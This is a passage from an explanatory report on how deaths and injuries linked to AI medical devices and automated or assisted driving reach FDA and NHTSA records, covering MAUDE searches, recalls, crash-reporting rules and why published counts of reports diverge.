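# Detecting deaths and injuries from deployed AI through adverse event reports, recalls and crash reports

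## How a death or injury becomes a regulator's record

An adverse event is a death, injury or malfunction that may be connected with a product already in use, whether or not the product caused it. Two US federal agencies run the main adverse event reporting systems for AI products that can physically hurt someone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including software that reads scans or calculates insulin doses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports on crashes of vehicles that drive themselves, or that steer and control speed while a human supervises. Both agencies depend heavily on companies to report on their own products.

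These reports matter because few AI devices reach the market with evidence about what happens to patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarizes a study of 1,357 authorized devices. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them, and researchers had evaluated only three devices on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Any injuries the other devices cause will mostly have to be detected after sale.

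### From a patient to the FDA's database

On January 18, 2019, a hospital patient had a Heart Flow Analysis, in which software estimates blood flow through the coronary arteries from a scan. The result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and underwent a CT scan. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the case from the FDA's files in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, so a report of it reached the agency. If the software in such a case missed a real narrowing of an artery, five things would have to happen before the public could read about it, and the record could be lost at any of them.

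Someone has to notice the harm before it can be reported. A false negative for heart disease causes no visible injury that day, and the patient goes home reassured. If a heart attack follows, it is part of the ordinary course of the disease, so it doesn't look like the result of a missed diagnosis.

Someone has to suspect the product, which means going back to the earlier scan and asking whether the software was wrong, the physician misread a correct output, or the artery got worse after that scan. A clinician at a different hospital may not know that software was used in the first reading.

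Then the suspicion has to reach the manufacturer or the FDA. The duties, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists them, depend on who holds the information:

| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To FDA | To FDA | To FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury | 30 calendar days; 5 work days in urgent cases |
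| Importer | To FDA and manufacturer | To FDA and manufacturer | To manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other "user facility" | To FDA and manufacturer | To manufacturer (to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty | 10 work days |

User facilities include nursing homes, surgical centers and outpatient clinics, but not physicians' offices. Individual clinicians, patients and carers may report voluntarily. Hospitals are not required to report malfunctions, so if a radiologist catches a dangerous error by AI software before it hurts anyone, the hospital does not have to tell anybody. The FDA partly makes up for this with MedSun, a network of over 300 clinical facilities (by the FDA's count in August 2026) that send device reports through a dedicated online system and work with the agency on what they find.

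Once the manufacturer hears of the problem, it must decide whether the event is reportable. Any written, electronic or oral allegation that a device is deficient counts as a complaint, and the company must evaluate each one. The test for reporting is loose. A death or serious injury qualifies if the device "may have caused or contributed" to it, including through user error, bad design or bad labeling. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report from the day it becomes aware of the event, which can be long after the injury. It has five days if the FDA has designated the event in advance or if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

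The malfunction test is harder to apply to AI than to a device like a pump, which has plainly malfunctioned when it breaks. A classifier that misses one tumor in ten may be performing as its maker specified, in which case each miss is an expected error. Babic and colleagues list other failures that are hard to classify as malfunctions: software that does poorly on a population unlike the one in its training data, gets worse as the mix of patients shifts, or works well on average but badly for one racial group. No single patient's case reveals any of these, so a manufacturer could review one complaint in good faith and see nothing to report.

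Finally, the FDA has to publish the report in a form that someone can find. Its public database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). NBER's *FDA Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* lists four record types in the files: a master event record, a device record, a patient record and free text. The master record gives the kind of report and its source, the patient record covers treatment and outcome, and the free text holds the narrative, which is usually the only place where a reader can learn what happened. Every report also has an event type, in practice death, injury or malfunction.

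Some information is also lost when reports are published. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal medical details, and *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a page on the agency's public data service, openFDA, gives a patient's age as an example of what may be removed. Other details were never in the reports. Of the 943 reports on AI devices that Babic and colleagues collected, 32% lacked the event date and all lacked the event location. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* that MAUDE's search page reaches back ten years and returns at most 500 records per search. The FDA offers older reports as downloads. MAUDE also leaves out the bulk summary reports that some manufacturers filed until April 2019.

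In March 2026 the FDA launched a single Adverse Event Monitoring System for all the products it regulates and said that it would replace MAUDE by the end of May. The changeover seems to have run late, or at least not to have ended MAUDE's monthly updates, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared in mid-August. The new system changes only the last of the five steps above. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the duty to report has not changed.

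The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. According to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, submitting a report is not evidence that the device caused or contributed to the outcome, and reporters should use the "death" category only if they believe the device was or may have been a factor. Reporters do not always follow this rule. Babic and colleagues found two deaths among their 943 reports, both involving users of the same blood glucose monitor. In one case, the family later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the caller described many health complications, and nothing pointed to the monitor as a cause. Counting deaths by the event-type field alone would have attributed both to AI devices, which neither report supports.

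### Recalls

A recall is a correction or removal of a product that breaks the law or is unsafe. *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, stresses that a device recall does not necessarily require users to return the product or even stop using it. For AI software, the correction is often an update. Companies start most device recalls themselves, and they must notify the FDA of those meant to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can also order a recall.

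The FDA sorts device recalls into three classes by the danger that the fault presents:

- Class I: a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious health consequences or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause harm.

The FDA classifies a recall by judging what harm the product could cause. A Class I recall may follow several deaths or none, so injuries can't be counted from the number of recalls in each class. Vehicle recalls have no such classes. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA and may remedy it with an over-the-air software update.

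### Which device reports concern AI

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorized, which it describes as incomplete. It compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in device classifications and in the public summaries of its authorization decisions, so a product whose summary does not mention machine learning can be missing. The list had 950 entries in August 2024, and the study that Shroff summarized in September 2026 counted 1,357. The current total is probably somewhat higher.

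MAUDE has no field that records whether a device uses AI. Boldrick and Fitzgerald list its search terms, which include brand name, model number, manufacturer, product code, product problem and authorization number. A product code identifies a type of device, and AI and conventional products can share a code. Searching the narratives for "artificial intelligence" finds only the reports whose writers knew about the AI and mentioned it.

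The codes for what went wrong are no better, and none of the most common ones mentions AI. Among device reports from April to August 2026, openFDA shows 156,996 uses of "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which would fit a misread scan or a faulty blood test. "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times, and 15,295 entries are marked as having no appropriate code available.

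Researchers therefore start with a list of AI devices, look up each device's identifiers and search MAUDE for matches. Babic and colleagues did this with FDA clearance files and a commercial database, which gave them 823 devices and 943 reports. The search misses AI devices that aren't on the list and reports whose identifiers are blank or wrong. It also returns reports of faults unrelated to the AI, such as a cracked casing.

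### From a crash to NHTSA's database

Vehicle reporting does have a marker for automation, because the duty to report depends on it. The engineering society SAE divides driving automation into levels, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts its definitions. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both together, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within a limited domain, such as a single city for a robotaxi, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the legal term changes from driver assistance to automated driving system.

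The Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it, not to drivers. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the number of these companies at 106. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021, and the current version took effect on June 16, 2025. In May 2026, after public comment, the agency decided to keep that version and said it plans to turn it into a regulation.

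A crash falls under the Order if it happened on a publicly accessible US road and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. "Engaged" takes in failed attempts: if the driver tried to switch the system on and it refused, that counts. NHTSA defends the 30 seconds as an allowance for the handover between machine and human, and for drivers who are confused about which of the two is driving. The company must then report within five calendar days of receiving notice if the crash involved any of the following:

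- a death;
- a person taken to hospital for treatment;
- a strike on a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists as well as pedestrians;
- an air bag deployment in any vehicle involved;
- for automated driving systems only, a tow-away of any vehicle involved.

Companies with automated driving systems must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if it is smaller but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. They don't have to report a crash in which another car lightly bumps a robotaxi at a red light. Level 2 driver assistance has no monthly reports, so a Level 2 car can be wrecked and towed without any report if no air bag opened, nobody went to hospital and nobody outside a car was struck.

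In a hypothetical crash, a privately owned car is running on Level 2 driver assistance. The driver sees a cyclist late and brakes, which switches the system off. Four seconds later the car knocks the cyclist down, leaving bruises. This is a five-day crash because the system was on within the 30 seconds before impact and the car hit a cyclist, which is enough whether or not the cyclist is injured.

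Unlike a missed narrowing in an artery, a crash is obvious to everyone present, but the software's role in it can go unnoticed. The police officer may not ask about it and the driver may not bring it up. Many Level 2 cars record little about whether the driver-assistance system was on, and their ability to send data to the manufacturer varies widely. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that accompanies the public data, acknowledges that a manufacturer may never learn of such a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Operators of automated driving systems usually have far better sensors and data links, and they tend to learn of a crash at once. As a result, a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data can look worse in the database than a competitor whose cars transmit almost none.

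If a company does hear of a crash, it has little room to argue that the information did not count as notice. The Order defines "notice" as information from any internal or external source, in any form, about a crash that happened or is alleged to have happened. This includes a news story, a customer's phone call or a lawsuit. The company must report whether or not it has verified the facts, and failure to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA prefers an unverified report while the evidence is fresh to a verified one later, and it turned down requests for independent checks. As a result, early reports often contain little detail. A company must pass on materially new information that it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to look for any.

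Judging whether an event is reportable, the step that gives a device manufacturer the most discretion, is therefore fairly mechanical for a car manufacturer. NHTSA releases the reports monthly, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. These items are much of what an outsider would need to judge whether the software was at fault. As with device reports, the filing itself does not establish fault. The cyclist's crash would enter the database whether the system failed to detect the bicycle or the cyclist swerved into the car's path.

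NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving systems, including 2,615 monthly reports. The figure for automated systems is higher partly because their reporting duty is wider and their data links are better, so the two totals cannot be compared directly.

### Passive and active surveillance

The FDA describes its device reports as passive surveillance, which means waiting for someone to notice a harm and report it. Active surveillance means searching routine records, such as health records or insurance claims, for harm among all users of a product, including harm that nobody reported. For example, an active system could compare the number of heart attacks among all patients whose scans went through a given program with the number among similar patients whose scans did not.

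Crash reporting is more passive than the technology might suggest. A robotaxi may transmit its own crash automatically, but NHTSA still waits for the company to file a report. The agency also checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. More active monitoring of AI medical devices is at an early stage. In November 2026, Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reported that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, was seeking US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, also urged hospitals buying such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

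### What a count of reports is made of

The number of reports of harm that arrive in a given period is the product of three quantities:

**reports received = exposure × harm rate × reporting fraction**

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as patients scanned or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use. The reporting fraction is the share of those events that reach the database, and is itself a product of the five steps. The identity covers only reports of actual harm, but real databases also include malfunctions that hurt nobody and deaths unrelated to the product.

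Suppose that hospitals run 2 million scans a year through some program and that its errors injure one patient in 5,000, or 400 people. Clinicians notice the harm in 200 of them and suspect the software in 50. They tell the manufacturer about 25, the manufacturer judges 20 reportable, and the FDA publishes all 20. The reporting fraction is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Here are four ways in which the following year might go:

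| Following year | Scans | Patients injured | Reporting fraction | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals use the program twice as much | 4 million | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| The program becomes twice as dangerous | 2 million | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Press coverage makes clinicians twice as likely to suspect it | 2 million | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| The program becomes twice as dangerous, but clinicians report half as often | 2 million | 800 | 2.5% | 20 |

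Reports double in the first three cases, but only in the second has the program itself become more dangerous. The third is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, a recall or a lawsuit rather than by more harm. In the fourth, the danger has doubled but the number of reports has stayed the same.

Neither agency's reports supply the missing terms. The FDA says its reports cannot establish how common an event is, because events are under-reported and information about how often people use a device is lacking. In 2026, NHTSA considered adding mileage to the Order and declined, saying the Order is an early-warning mechanism and was not built for comparing companies' technology. It can ask for mileage later, in an investigation. In the example, the number of scans would be enough to identify the first case, but telling the second from the third would require a count of injured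 patients that did not depend on reports.

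## Adverse event reports on AI-enabled medical devices

Every count of adverse events involving AI devices is made by matching a list of products to reports in MAUDE, and published totals range from 266 reports to at least 1,401. These totals count reports, not people harmed by AI, and many of the reports describe problems that have little to do with AI, such as scanners that stop mid-scan, expired test strips, and X-ray arms that move without a command.

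### The searches

The first researchers to look for adverse event reports on AI-enabled devices started with 508 products that earlier articles and a radiology society's directory had described as AI. They searched for each product by authorization number and name, then read the manufacturer's documents to confirm that it used machine learning, meaning AI that learns its task from examples. This left 266 reports on 25 devices, from January 2015 to October 2021. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% near misses, according to the evidence overview in *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). The researchers dropped one product with 11,848 reports, more than forty times the final total, because they found no evidence that it used machine learning.

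Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports covering 2010 to 2023, of which 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. The 823 devices in their study came to market in the same years, nearly all through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The 823 are almost certainly all the devices they searched for, not just those with reports, because other searches have found reports on only about one AI device in twenty.

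In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE in November 2024 for the authorization numbers of the 691 devices on the FDA's list that the agency had authorized by July 2023. They found 489 reports on 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices (95%) had no reports.

Lin and colleagues also found that 2.0% of the devices authorized from 2021 onwards had a report, compared with 7.1% of the older ones. The comparison doesn't adjust for time on the market, which was more than twenty years for some of the older devices and less than two for some of the newer ones, so it doesn't show that AI devices are getting safer.

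Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 devices to reports up to August 2024 by manufacturer and product name. They recorded only whether a device had any reports, not how many. They found reports on 52 devices, or 5.8%, close to the 5.2% that Lin and colleagues got by matching numbers. They also searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, and found another 25 devices with a known problem but no matching report in MAUDE.

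The largest count comes from a February 2026 Reuters article, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. It counted at least 1,401 adverse event reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which by then had 1,357 entries.

| Search | Devices searched | Reports up to | Matched by | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 508 | October 2021 | Number and name, then a check for machine learning | 266 reports on 25 devices |
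| Babic and colleagues | 823 | End of 2023 | FDA clearance files and a commercial database | 943 reports |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | November 2024 | Authorization number | 489 reports on 36 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | Manufacturer and device name | Reports on 52 devices |
| Reuters | 1,357 | October 2025 | Presence on the FDA's list | At least 1,401 reports |

A more ambitious search has yet to produce a published total. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) set out a plan to cover the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, with two people screening each record independently. The team expected to submit its results by the end of 2024, but in late November 2026 the journal's list of works citing the plan still contained no results paper.

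Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, explain in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* why the work was so slow. They had to devise a separate search for each country's database because terms, product names and search functions all differed. They tried to sort the reports with automated text analysis but found it too inaccurate, so they read reports by hand and took samples. They compare the resulting picture to driving in severe fog, where a driver can see enough to avoid a truck but not to spot anything less obvious.

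Other countries publish little data that could fill the gaps. Australia's database indexes the word "software" but no term for AI. The United Kingdom publishes field safety notices, which describe what a manufacturer did about a problem and may not mention individual patients. When Ong and colleagues reviewed 20 regulatory databases in May 2025, China and India kept their adverse event databases closed to the public, Singapore restricted access to manufacturers and healthcare professionals, and the European Union's central database did not yet have a working section for adverse events.

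### Why the totals differ

The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. The Reuters count runs four years past the end of the first search, and the FDA authorized hundreds of AI devices in that time. But Lin and colleagues found only about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues, even though their search period ended ten months later.

The list of devices probably matters more. Babic and colleagues listed 132 more products, and two products supplied 594 of their 943 reports. A list or matching rule that missed both would lower the total by more than the gap between the two studies. Neither paper gives enough detail about the other's devices to confirm that this happened.

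Matching by authorization number is precise but misses many reports. The first team found that few device reports were linked to a number. A product can also have several numbers, because a manufacturer may need a new authorization when it changes the product. The 1,080 radiology entries on the FDA's list from 2015 to 2025 cover 870 distinct devices. Matching therefore misses reports filed under an earlier or later number than the one on the list, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

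Matching by name finds some of those reports but can also bring in reports from before the product had any AI. The TruDi surgical navigation system, for example, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning. The first team guarded against this in its name searches by accepting only incidents dated after the device's approval, but this also excludes reports with no event date.

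The total also depends on how much of each device is counted. The FDA's list includes entire CT scanners and ultrasound machines in which AI may do a single job, such as cleaning up the image, so every fault in such a machine enters the total, whether or not the AI was running. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, avoids this by including only stand-alone AI software, from radiotherapy planning to cancer detection. However, this approach leaves out AI inside machines, where a wrong output can move a needle or set a dose of radiation.

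Researchers disagree about which products contain AI. The first team excluded many reports on blood glucose meters because the documents showed no machine learning in the meters themselves, only that a separate AI program could analyze their readings. Babic and colleagues included a glucose meter, which accounted for 275 of the reports and both deaths in their data. Ong and colleagues checked the documents behind some entries on the FDA's list and doubted that the agency had classified all of them correctly.

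### A few products supply most of the reports

Two products account for 63% of the reports in Babic and colleagues' data. One is a bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes by mass spectrometry, with 319 reports. The other is DarioHealth's Dario Blood Glucose Monitoring System, a meter that people buy for themselves and read through a phone app. The reports from the first search were even more concentrated, with one model of mammography machine accounting for 184 of the 266 (69%).

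Babic and colleagues report an even higher concentration, with fewer than five devices accounting for more than 98% of the adverse events, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% does not fit their own table, which breaks the 943 reports down by product code. The four largest codes hold 776 reports, or 82%, and four devices can't belong to more than four codes, so they can't account for more than 82% of the reports. The figure would fit if it meant that over 98% of the *devices* had fewer than five reports each, but that is a guess. Either way, the total depends heavily on a handful of companies.

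Most of the reports on the bioMérieux instrument concern misidentified microbes. The instrument compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and many of the errors seem to come from gaps in that library. Misidentifying an infection can kill a patient, but Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the errors were or whether the AI caused them. The Dario reports mostly concern wrong glucose readings, and many of them describe mistakes by the user. One person had used an expired cartridge of test strips, and the company recorded that another "realized that it was his own mistake".

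Nobody has published how often people use these two products compared with other AI devices, so there is no way to compare rates of adverse events or to conclude from this that the two are unusually dangerous. Babic and colleagues also raise the possibility that these manufacturers simply report more diligently than others. A less diligent company would file fewer reports about an equally faulty product. Some of the filings suggest such diligence. For example, DarioHealth reported deaths that nobody had blamed on its meter.

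A device with few reports can seem safer than it is. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' vital signs remotely, had only two reports, both of malfunctions in which it failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Nobody was seriously harmed either time, but these two reports may deserve more attention than two hundred about test strips.

The absence of adverse event reports also doesn't mean that a product works. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program that emergency physicians find useless and start to ignore. Nobody considers this a malfunction, so nobody tells the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has no report to file.

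### How often the AI is involved

In the first search, 82% of the reports were about problems getting data into the device. These were mostly mechanical and electrical failures, such as machines that would not start, parts that came loose and scans that stopped halfway. Only 25 of the 266 reports (9%) were mainly about an algorithm producing a wrong result. Those included mistaken estimates of blood flow in the heart, higher-than-expected insulin doses, and a contraceptive app that got the date of ovulation wrong. The share is low partly because of the one mammography machine, but algorithm errors would still make up at most 30% of the reports without it.

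Of the 43 reports that described harm, 23 were about extra exposure to X-rays, usually because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. In three more, a moving part of a mammography machine struck the patient. The devices contained AI, but a conventional machine could have caused these harms in the same way.

In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues directly examined the AI's role in 429 device reports. They judged 108 (25%) potentially related to AI, while another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to decide. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 25% to about 60%.

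Reuters used a cruder test and found that at least 115 of its 1,401 reports (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Such a count can overstate or understate the number of AI errors, because a report that mentions software may be about a frozen screen, and a report that a scan "missed a lesion" may describe an AI error without using any of those words.

The official problem codes also do not separate AI problems from other software problems, because the software category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. In Ren and colleagues' data, 77 devices had a device report, a European notice or both. Software problems were the most common, recorded for 38 devices, followed by usage problems (31) and unexpected output (26). For 18 devices, at least one record had a code meaning that there was too little information to classify the problem.

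A few reports explicitly blame the AI. In June 2025, somebody told the FDA that Sonio Detect, which helps analyze prenatal ultrasound scans, had a faulty algorithm that "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report did not mention any harm to patients. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

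Even when a report is this specific, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is correct. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to screen out false alarms, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed and some to user confusion, and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but the public record offers no way to choose between its count of one failure and the 16 reported in MAUDE.

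User errors made up only 18 of the 266 reports in the first search, but 10 of the 18 (56%) described harm, compared with 13% of the reports about device problems. Six of the 18 involved a consumer heart monitor. One of the six came from a buyer who complained about the labeling after learning too late that people with pacemakers should not use the device. In the other five, people took a reading while having a heart attack, and the device reported a normal heart rhythm. Heart rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, and the device was not designed to detect heart attacks. One of these people delayed seeking care because of the result. The manufacturer classed these as user errors, though someone with chest pain could easily take a "normal" result as reassurance.

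The reporting rules probably make the contrast look larger than it is. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they often have no duty to report a user's mistake with a properly working device unless someone dies or is seriously injured. Harmless user errors are therefore less likely to enter the database than harmless malfunctions, which raises the proportion of reported user errors that end in harm.

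### Event types that mislead

Counting event types instead of reading the thousands of narratives can include deaths that the device may not have caused. Babic and colleagues' data contain two examples, both involving glucose meters. DarioHealth filed both under "death" after hearing from the users' spouses, on November 30, 2018 and February 6, 2019, although neither report gives any reason to blame the meter. If the first team was right about glucose meters, the two people may not even have been using AI.

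The false negative from the Heart Flow Analysis in January 2019 is a harder case, because the result was wrong and the patient was harmed. When the patient returned with chest pain, a CT scan revealed the error, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury. It then investigated and found that the software had worked properly and that an analyst had made a mistake.

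HeartFlow followed the rules by reporting an "injury", because user error counts under the FDA's reporting test. Babic and colleagues seem too strict in calling the label wrong on the grounds that the device did not cause the injury. The label does not, however, show which part of the process failed. In software of this type, AI extracts the shape of the coronary arteries from the scan, and a physics model then calculates the blood flow through them. In this case a human analyst was also involved. An error at any of these steps gives the patient the same wrong result and appears in MAUDE as the same event type. The finding that the analyst was at fault comes from HeartFlow alone. Babic and colleagues would like someone independent to investigate serious injuries and deaths before companies file their reports, though that would be hard to do within a 30-day deadline.

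A report that mentions a death can also be filed under another event type. The first team found an anonymous report about software that calculates insulin doses. The writer complained that the software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively and mentioned "several unfortunate outcomes including one patient death". The report was filed in MAUDE under "other", so a search for deaths would have missed it. The manufacturer could not confirm the events, and the report gave too little detail for anyone else to do so.

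The only report in that search with "death" as its event type involved an ultrasound scan that failed to show a leaking heart valve after the user had changed the manufacturer's image settings. Treatment came late and the patient died, but nobody could say how much difference the delay had made.

In Babic and colleagues' data, malfunctions make up 91% of reports on AI devices and 77% of reports on other devices. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI devices hurt fewer people per report. Especially for diagnostic software, "malfunction" can mean only that nobody had connected the wrong result with an injury when the company filed the report. The manufacturer knows the reading was wrong but may never hear what happened to the patient.

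### Missing details

A careful reader could correct many of these labels if the rest of the report were complete. Babic and colleagues checked four fields and found that reports on AI devices had more gaps than device reports in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
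| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts of reports in which that field was blank or marked "no information" add up to 610 of 943, or 65%. That is still well above the figure for devices generally.

The difference may have nothing to do with AI. One consumer glucose meter accounted for 29% of the reports, so many of the people reporting were patients at home. In one report, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. Another report records several follow-up attempts that got no reply. Reports on a glucose meter without AI would have the same problem. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of the product mix would require comparing AI devices with conventional devices of the same type, which Babic and colleagues did not do.

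The missing fields matter more for AI than for most products, because the same program can perform well in one hospital and badly in another. If ten hospitals each report one wrong result, an investigator would want to know whether they serve similar patients, but the location field is empty every time. Software updates add to the problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI in which 44.9% of devices had changed software versions. Unless a report identifies the version in use, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the current version or one the company has already replaced.

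### What so few recorded deaths imply

The searches that give a number found at most five deaths in total: two in the first search, two in Babic and colleagues' data and one in Lin and colleagues' data. Some deaths may have been counted twice because the search periods overlap. Nobody has established that an AI error killed the patient in any of the four cases with published details.

This is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that AI errors cause *N* deaths over some period and that each has an independent chance *f* of reaching MAUDE in a form that readers would recognize. The probability of seeing no such report is then about e^(−*fN*), which drops below 5% only when *fN* is greater than about 3. By that threshold, an empty record is compatible with as many as 60 deaths if one in 20 is reported, 300 if one in 100 is, and 3,000 if one in 1,000 is. These figures are upper limits at the 5%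 threshold, not estimates of how many people have died, and nobody knows which value of *f* is right for AI devices. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no estimate in the literature of AI-related harm relative to the amount of use.

The chance that harm is reported also varies greatly by type of device. When surgical navigation software misplaces an instrument, or a dosing program recommends far too much insulin, the harm tends to follow within minutes or hours, and the staff know which device they were using. If AI were often killing patients this way, a cluster of reports would probably have appeared by now, so the small number of reported deaths is mildly reassuring about such products. It is much less reassuring about software that reads scans, because a cancer that the software missed may not kill the patient until years later. Radiology accounts for 77% of the devices in Lin and colleagues'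 study.

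## Mandatory crash reports on driver assistance and automated driving

The hardest step in counting device reports is identifying which products contain AI. This step is mostly unnecessary for crash data, because NHTSA's Standing General Order makes the use of automation a condition for reporting. NHTSA keeps reports on Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems in separate files, and the counts in both have grown steeply.

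About 85% of reported Level 2 crashes involved Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Electrek counted 3,763 such crashes after merging NHTSA's current and archived files and keeping only the latest version of each report.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. A team of analysts at NHTSA, where Wiacek works, classified each crash. The table shows the 1,437 that involved cars and other light vehicles, beside Tesla's Level 2 crashes for the first half of each year.

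| Year | Tesla Level 2 crashes, January to June | Automated driving crashes, light vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 65 (July to December) |
| 2022 | 180 | 148 |
| 2023 | 261 | 295 |
| 2024 | 269 | 495 |
| 2025 | 476 | 434 (January to June) |
| 2026 | 826 | – |

The newest months are always incomplete. Electrek's count for May 2026 rose from 68 to 207 when NHTSA released its next file. The newest figures come from a financial newsletter piece, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), which counted 950 Tesla crashes with air bag deployments from January to September 2026, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Electrek's count of all Tesla crashes grew by only 73% over the first half of the year. The gap may be due to the different periods, but Tesla may also have filled in the air bag field differently since NHTSA changed the form in June 2025.

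NHTSA's estimates of annual report volume are much higher than these counts. The agency expects 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 driver assistance, and said in May 2026 that this was consistent with what it had been receiving. According to Electrek's figures, Tesla had 1,393 crashes in the year to June 2026. If that was 85% of the total, the whole industry had about 1,640. Part of the difference could come from late filings, multiple reports on one crash, or reports that don't state the type of automation, which NHTSA puts in a third file. Tesla's share may also have fallen below 85%, which would make the industry total higher.

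NHTSA expects 5,425 initial reports a year for automated driving systems, compared with 434 light-vehicle crashes in the first half of 2025. If crashes kept growing at the recent rate of about 75% a year, the annual total would not pass 5,425 until 2029. NHTSA says it based the estimate partly on reports already received, so either robotaxi crashes multiplied after June 2025 or the estimate is too high.

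### Deaths and injuries

In the first ten months of reporting, to May 2022, Level 2 crashes caused at least six deaths and five serious injuries, according to the news site Teslarati. Over the same period, companies reported 130 crashes of automated driving systems. None was fatal, one involved a serious injury and 15 involved milder injuries, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

Later in 2022, NHTSA's data showed 11 more deaths in Level 2 crashes, ten involving Teslas and one involving a Ford pickup. Ford said that it had to report fatal crashes quickly and had later found that the truck did not have a Level 2 system (Fortune, 2022).

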